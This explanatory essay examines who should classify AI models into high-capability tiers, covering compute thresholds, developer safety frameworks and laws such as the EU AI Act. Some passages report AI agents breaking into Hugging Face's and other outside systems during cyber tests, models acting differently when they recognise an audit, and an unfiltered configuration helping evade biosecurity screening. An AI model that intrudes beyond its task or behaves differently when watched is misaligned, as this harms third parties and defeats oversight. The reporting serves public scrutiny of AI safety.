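# Who should decide which AI models count as high-capability and so face stricter obligations

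## What is being decided when a model is called high-capability?

Several governments and many leading AI developers sort AI models by how much harm the models could do. A developer whose model lands in the top category takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it against theft, reporting to an authority or holding back its release. These categories have many names ("frontier models", "covered models", "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk"), but all are high tiers, meaning that they carry stricter obligations because of what the models can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this wording was too imprecise for a regulator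 to use, so whoever makes it precise decides which companies take on the extra duties.

### One model enters a high tier

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model named Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattack. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, the published policy in which a developer sets its own tiers and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person supplies only the goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models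 to do so.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the next level down, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The label therefore affected work inside the company first. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it extended this monitoring to customers' use of tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) described as having a "significant compute cost". At first, only a small group of testers was to have access to the model's most advanced cyber functions.

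Some of the delay had another cause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the likely Critical label as reasons for slowing down, and its published figures do not show how much of the delay each caused.

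### Five decisions inside one question

OpenAI made nearly all the decisions in classifying Astra. It chose to sort models by their cyberattack capabilities, defined the threshold for Critical, ran the tests and applied the label. Asking "who decides?" treats these separate decisions as one. The first is choosing the criterion, which is the property used to sort models. The second is setting the threshold, the value of that property at which a model enters the tier. The third is measuring the model, and the fourth is assigning the label. Someone may also hear an appeal, either from a developer who thinks the label too strict or from an outsider who thinks it too lenient.

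Two American measures divide the work of classifying models differently. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the final text of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a high tier for models with advanced cyber capability.

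| Decision | OpenAI's label for Astra | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion | OpenAI | State legislature (computing power and cost of training) | The president (cyber capability) |
| Set the threshold | OpenAI | Legislature; from 2027 a state agency could reset the computing figure | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Measure the model | OpenAI, with expert assessors | The developer, for cost | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark |
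| Assign the label | OpenAI | Nobody: the numbers settle it | NSA |
| Hear an appeal | A committee of OpenAI's board has oversight | Ordinary courts | Nobody named; the order creates no right enforceable in court |

An outsider can also do the measuring without taking over any other part of the decision. SecureBio, a biological-risk group, had access to a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI still assigned the label, rating the model High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

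The five decisions call for different qualifications. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It says that AI companies have the greatest technical expertise and the closest view of the technology, which are reasons to involve them in measurement. It also says that how much risk a society should accept is a matter for public deliberation and governments. That judgement is made mostly when the threshold is set, so it is consistent to want companies to run the tests and legislators to set the threshold.

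### What can a criterion measure?

Three kinds of criterion are in use or under discussion: training compute, measured capability, and the size or reach of the developer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two figures that the developer knows in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, a web essay, ties the rule to 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

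For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below California's of 10^26. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth as many.

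The formula covers only the main stage of training, so it leaves out the compute used in later reinforcement learning. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

Compute's main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins and an inspector can check it later. Anderljung and colleagues add that it tracks the developer's ability to afford compliance, since large amounts of compute are expensive. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that scores rise with compute, but also that recent models beat older ones that had the same amount. This gap between compute and capability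 now matters in practice. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Replying to backslashN on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's very strongest models may well have used more.

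Measures based only on the first stage of training miss still more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after that stage. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure of text prediction does not depend on reinforcement learning.

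A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too low in one respect and too high in another. As training runs grow, it covers more models, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of them or keep raising the threshold. But as methods improve, dangerous models need less compute, which is a reason to lower it, so no single number solves both problems. *Legal Considerations* notes that both the EU's AI Act and an early draft of SB 1047 added a capability test alongside the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and closer study, and the results would inform which safeguards are appropriate.

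Measured capability is closer to what the rules are meant to address. A model that can break into a hardened browser enters the high-capability tier however little its developer spent on training. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule based on test results comes too late to govern most of the training.

The third kind of criterion concerns the developer or its market. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the European Commission may consider how many users a model has. These figures indicate who can afford compliance and how many people a fault would reach. They don't measure what a model can do, and a small company's dangerous model can fall below the thresholds, so they work better alongside another criterion than alone.

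### Why capability is hard to measure

A model's score depends on how the tester words the request, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change the score again after release. By contrast, a lorry weighs the same on any accurate scale, and a toxicologist who gives a fixed dose under a fixed protocol can expect another laboratory to get a broadly similar result.

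A success in such a test is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which proves that it can find such flaws. If it had failed, the testers would have learned only that their methods had not brought out the ability. Caputo and colleagues so treat capability evaluations as lower bounds on what a model can do. They warn that better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can move an already released model into a higher tier without any change to the model itself.

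Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Once the leading models all score near the top, neither the test nor a threshold based on its scores can distinguish between them.

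Classifying a model also means deciding which version to test. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from the access it gives vetted security workers, which is less restricted than what ordinary customers get. SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model. An early one, with the outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Two people could in good faith label the same model differently if one assessed it with safeguards and the other without. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI, addressed this by counting a model's dangerous abilities even where the developer had added safeguards against their use.

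### Two errors and who pays for them

Anyone who classifies models with instruments this rough will sometimes put a model in the wrong tier. Under-classification means placing it in a lower tier than the criteria warrant, and over-classification means placing it in a higher one. The criteria themselves can also be flawed, so a model can be classified correctly under the rule and still be in the wrong tier for the rule's purpose.

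When a model is placed in too low a tier, the harm falls largely on people who had no say in the decision. McCandlish gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which he says escaped regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 line alone. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, had not built the model or chosen the threshold.

A tier that is too high burdens the developer first, through delay and the use of computing power, and then its customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. It may also interrupt defenders looking for flaws in their own systems. These interruptions are justified only if Astra belongs in the Critical tier. Competition can suffer as well. David Sacks, a former White House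 adviser on AI, argued that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported.

Whoever classifies a model can choose whether to risk placing it too high or too low. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier, with a wider margin where measurement is poor or the possible harm is worse. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it tightened its controls after finding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had. A buffer shifts the burden of the remaining errors from bystanders to developers and users. How far to shift it is a value judgment that test results cannot settle.

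### Five tests for a classifier

A company, an intelligence agency and a drug regulator are very different classifiers, but five tests apply to all of them.

Speed is the time from new evidence to a new label or threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within days of the first strong results. A US agency takes several months to several years to change a regulation through the usual public notice-and-comment process, according to *Legal Considerations*, although it can skip steps for good cause.

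Caputo and colleagues think a sound estimate of risk needs two kinds of expertise. Developers know best how to draw out what a model can do, while governments are better placed to know what hostile groups are trying to do.

Independence means that whoever classifies a model has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. A developer under competitive pressure has a reason to cut corners. The same paper warns that auditors and public authorities can also come to serve the industry they check, so being outside the company is not enough to make them independent.

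Consistent classification gives similar models similar labels, whoever makes them. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for its ability to improve AI systems and rated GPT-6.2 Sol below High. OpenAI could at least compare the two models under one framework. When each developer writes its own framework, equally capable models from different companies may end up in different tiers.

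A label is open to challenge if those affected can see the grounds for it and contest it before someone with the power to change it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA would label models using a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). However, publishing a test of cyberattack capability could help attackers and let developers train their models for the answers. Openness also takes time, and the comment period that lets the public correct a regulator is one reason regulators are slow.

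## How do developers classify their own models?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each write a safety framework and classify their own models under it. The frameworks cover different harms, and the companies commit to different measures when a model crosses a threshold.

### The tiers at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering help with known weapons and CB-2 covering help with new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at subterfuge to commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research.

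Anthropic defines that last threshold in detail. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly the main cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, and using AI tools to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed would not count.

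Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

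Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattack, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. The company also sets a lower alert threshold for its tests, so staff have time to respond before a model reaches the critical level.

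| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical capability; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research |
| What a crossing triggers | For weapons, misuse filters, vetted access and security controls; for sabotage, a published account of risk and monitoring; for research, close logging of the company's own AI development | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Protection against theft of the model, and a written safety case before release |
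| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

Developers' lists of harms differ. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, the ability that put Astra in OpenAI's top tier. Anthropic tests for this ability and filters dangerous requests, but no test score would move a model into a higher tier. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how customers may use its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons for that choice unconvincing (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

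Crossing a threshold may also bind a company less than the word suggests. Anthropic promises only what it will do regardless of its competitors, and sets out separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, the promises for both weapons thresholds amount to keeping at least the company's existing protections. For CB-2, Anthropic would also extend those protections to more uses of the model and share warnings about specific threats with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry at CB-2 is far more demanding, and would probably mean security at the fourth of five levels on a scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

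*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

### Three wordings of the biological threshold

All three companies try to describe when a model would help someone of modest skill cause mass casualties. Anthropic's CB-1 applies when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. OpenAI's High threshold applies when a model gives people with a similar background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when, in scenarios the company has defined beforehand,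 a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

These thresholds would classify some models differently. A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin but not through spreading it would reach OpenAI's High threshold but arguably not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the toxin. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so its assessors have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's fixed comparison year keeps the baseline from rising as new models become ordinary. Anthropic sets no such year for CB-1, though for CB-2 it suggests comparing with a world that had only the best models of 2023.

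The higher thresholds differ more. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To reach this threshold, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. With its help, the team must be able to take a new weapon from design to dissemination, and the weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. Google DeepMind has no second level for these weapons.

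Anthropic asks whether a model can replace a leading expert, while OpenAI asks whether it helps an expert achieve more. A test showing that scientists work much faster with a model is direct evidence on OpenAI's question but weaker evidence on Anthropic's.

### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and readers can follow the decision on chemical and biological weapons from start to finish in the published record.

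The company ran these evaluations on the underlying model, without the extra safeguards that customers encounter, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. The safeguards also would not stop someone who stole the model or used a successful jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's restrictions.

Some of the evidence came from sets of problems that software can mark. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) describes one such test, in which a model designs new proteins to a specification. The earlier model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0%, against 40.4% for its predecessor. For its most capable models, Anthropic adds tests with human participants and red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to judge how much real help it gives. The specialists working with Opus 5.5 found that it had trouble producing new ideas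 and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise failed to notice.

Anthropic then had to classify Opus 5.5 from this evidence, and no score automatically determined the label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model with Mythos 5.1, which performed about as well. Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of certain weaknesses, and Opus 5.5 still had several of them. Anthropic reasoned that a model with those weaknesses cannot take the place of a scarce expert, so it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well and treated it as having reached CB-1.

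Anthropic gave different safeguards to two models in the same tier, CB-1. Opus 5.5 got the broader biology filters that Anthropic had built for its strongest models. These filters also block some research with both good and harmful uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, got narrower filters.

Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approves deployment decisions that rest on these assessments. Anthropic published the outcome in a system card, which accompanies a new model. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report covering all its released models and some that only its staff use. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final determination and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

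Classifying a model by comparing it with others saves work and is reasonable if models improve gradually, but a mistake about one model can carry over to the next. Anthropic judged Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, to be below CB-2 partly because stronger models, including Opus 5.5, were below it. It had placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because Mythos 5.1 was, and it had assessed Mythos 5.1 by comparison with Mythos 5. In the model summary reproduced on the web page *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic misclassified Mythos 5, several later classifications may be wrong too.

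### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the CB-1 label as a precaution, not because it had shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon. In its discussion of Mythos 5.1, the company said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing, and it treated the newer ones the same way because they were at least about as capable.

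In precautionary classification, a developer applies the higher tier because it cannot rule the capability out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. After trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, red teaming by experts, and virology tests, the company could not rule out a significant contribution from the model. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company therefore released the model under its stricter protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra in August 2026.

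Normally the higher tier applies only once evaluators show that a model has a dangerous ability, but under precaution it applies unless they show that the model does not. The argument for precaution is that one error does much more harm than the other. Suppose leaving a dangerous model in the lower tier would do 50 times as much damage as putting a harmless one in the higher tier. The higher tier is then the better choice as soon as the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but a ratio below 50 could still justify a company in applying the higher tier long before it has proof.

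Precaution is also easier to administer. Once a company has built the filters and trained the staff, keeping the next model in the tier costs little, and the company can stop arguing over a question it cannot settle by testing.

However, no framework makes the method automatic at every threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the benefit of the doubt on CB-2, after refusing it to Opus 4 on the lower threshold. It faced the same difficulty with automated research in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Instead of placing the model in the higher tier, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to what that tier would have required. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*,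 thought the release was right but the process behind it was breaking down.

A company that adopts the safeguards without the label protects the public about as well, as long as it keeps to them. But outsiders don't get a clear public statement that the model has reached the higher level of danger.

### Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity filters and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

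*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Expert participants used the model in two demanding research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare earths scenario, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older.

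No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though one could think from the preceding numbers alone that the threshold was close. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at telling whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as more novel than they were. CB-2 requires a substitute for a leading specialist, and such judgement is much of what a specialist provides, so the conclusion fits the wording of the threshold.

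Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects to the method, in which staff gather data, see the numbers rise a little and then decide by feel whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not stated in advance what result would count as crossing it. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal the resulting jump in capability beforehand.

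The objection is serious because the whole argument depends on the model's weaknesses. Better software around the model, or a user who knows its faults, might partly make up for its weaknesses in expert judgement and use of the literature. A fixed pass mark would at least prevent Anthropic from changing the threshold after seeing the results. The company does have such a number for automated research. It expects a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85% on problems that its own engineers had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. But a pass mark on a poor test can also mislead, and nobody has yet built a test of scientific judgement that experts trust enough to settle the matter.

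### What METR found when it checked

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of these judgements. The most persistent has been METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

METR's October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating had been "very low" until Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The "low" rating rests on a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

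Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

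METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That is an uncomfortable reason to rely on, since each new model is more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

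One reason to doubt the methods is that models increasingly recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, reviewers with access to the model's internal workings found that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic publishes these numbers but, according to cheema, gives little or no estimate of how differently the model would behave if it thought the situation was real. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

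METR then reviewed the section on automated research in more depth, with extensive non-public data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

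Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision to leave Mythos 5.2 below the automated research threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had reported that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. The disagreement may come partly from how the threshold is defined. Anthropic requires the overall pace of progress to double, measured against the fastest long stretch it saw before AI contributed much, so a large boost to research does not count if other things slow progress down. Anthropic clarified that point on 8 July, a week before the date at which METR assessed the models.

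### Should a company judge its own model?

The main argument for self-classification is that developers have more information about their models than anyone else. Before Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It assessed whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could test the model on problems its engineers had faced in the past and consult its records of how fast work was going. An outsider could use such material only if the company shared it, as Anthropic did for METR's November review.

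Speed also matters, because a developer can release several models in quick succession. Between the start of September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic had to classify Fable and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable and Mythos 5.2, all of which it released in that period. An agency that took three months over each decision would not have finished any of them before the next model arrived. Companies have also sometimes chosen the less convenient classification. OpenAI slowed its own work by treating Astra as Critical, and Anthropic put Opus 4 in a higher tier although its evidence was inconclusive.

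This conflicts with the old principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Anthropic sells the models it classifies, picks the tests, decides which weaknesses are disqualifying and can reword the thresholds. Its policy requires external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and the company's officers or its oversight bodies consider the public version heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, and Anthropic has allowed METR's reviews without being obliged to. But a developer that fails to recognise that a model has crossed the threshold, whether by mistake or because it prefers not to, also avoids the compulsory review that might have caught the error.

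This can happen without bad faith. The people who built a model may be too ready to accept a reassuring interpretation of ambiguous results, and most of the results at CB-2 and the research threshold are ambiguous. So far, METR and Mowshowitz have mostly agreed with Anthropic about how dangerous its models are, but they have had much less confidence in the methods Anthropic used to decide this.

Separate frameworks also make labels hard to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for self-improvement, while Mythos 5.2 falls below Anthropic's research threshold. OpenAI's High tier requires the equivalent of a good assistant, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a model that could replace a whole research staff or double the pace of progress. The labels therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, though a customer or a legislator might infer that.

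Anthropic does not defend the arrangement as permanent. It warns in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

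## How do the laws in force draw the line?

Four laws already take part of this decision away from developers: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each uses training compute to set the boundary of its high tier and relies on the developer to count the operations, so developers still make the first classification. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then reject a developer's arguments for leaving the tier and can add models below the compute threshold. California gives no official a comparable power, and New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition.

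### Two routes into the EU's high tier

The AI Act's high tier consists of systemic-risk models, a subset of the general-purpose AI models that can competently perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model falls into this tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

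The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model that would have met this definition in 2023 may therefore not meet it today, because newer models have overtaken it. Assessors are to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but the article doesn't specify which benchmarks or what score a model must reach.

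The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The legislators explain this choice in *Recital 111*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, where they call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and treat the figure as a starting point. They also accept that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release, when businesses begin to use it, whereas the compute figure is available long before then.

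At first the threshold covered very few models. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, reported that the Commission believed it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. In early 2025, the European Commission estimated in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

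A developer whose model enters the tier has four main duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source developers in the tier also lose the exemptions from documentation duties that other open-source developers have.

### What the developer has to count

The EU counts all the computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by software). This is broader than the rule of thumb based on parameters and training tokens, which covers only the main stage of training.

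Developers may choose how to calculate the total, and the European Commission suggests two approaches. The first uses the model's architecture, as the rule of thumb does. The second uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the time they ran. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that. The total is 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. An inspector could compare this total with the company's records of its data centres.

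A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. For example, a developer might spend 5 × 10^25 operations training a large model, 10^24 having it write private training material, and 4 × 10^24 training a smaller model from scratch on that material. The smaller model's official total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even though it may have inherited much of the larger model's ability. This transfer, called distillation, is one of the least compute-intensive ways to get a capable model under a compute threshold.

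For now, the Commission counts all versions that the same company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the company calls them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as one model with two sets of safeguards, would count once. The Commission chose this rule because nobody has found a good way to say which later changes are big enough to make a new model. Under this rule, outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to know whether a release is legally new. Whether it is new can affect when the law applies, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A product launched today could still get the later deadline if it comes from an old enough training run.

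A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original compute for a systemic-risk model, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. Modest fine-tuning that adds a dangerous skill would fall far below them, so the authorities would have to rely on the broader test of significant change.

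### Notice and rebuttal

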